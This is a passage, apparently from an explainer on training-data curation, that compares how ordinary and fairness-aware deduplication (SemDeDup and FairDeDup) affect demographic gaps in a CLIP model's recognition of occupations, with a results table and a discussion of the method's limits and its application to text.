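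The team trained one CLIP model on all the images and one on the half that each method kept. They then measured how often each model recognised people's occupations and similar roles in photographs. The table shows the average gap between groups, in percentage points:

| Groups compared | All images | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
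| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

FairDeDup undid about half of the damage that ordinary deduplication did for gender and skin tone, but widened the gap between middle-aged and younger people. Choosing the images took about an hour on one machine, and general accuracy barely changed. But the method relies on an existing CLIP model to match people to descriptions, so it inherits that model's biases. It also can't balance across groups of images. If male dancers fall into one group and female dancers into another, it has no women to choose from in the first group.

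Developers may have less of this kind of choice with text, because near-duplicate pages usually mention the same people. Deduplication could still help. Hundreds of sites may carry the same agency report of a crime, but a memoir usually appears on only one, so deleting copies should raise the memoir's share of the text.
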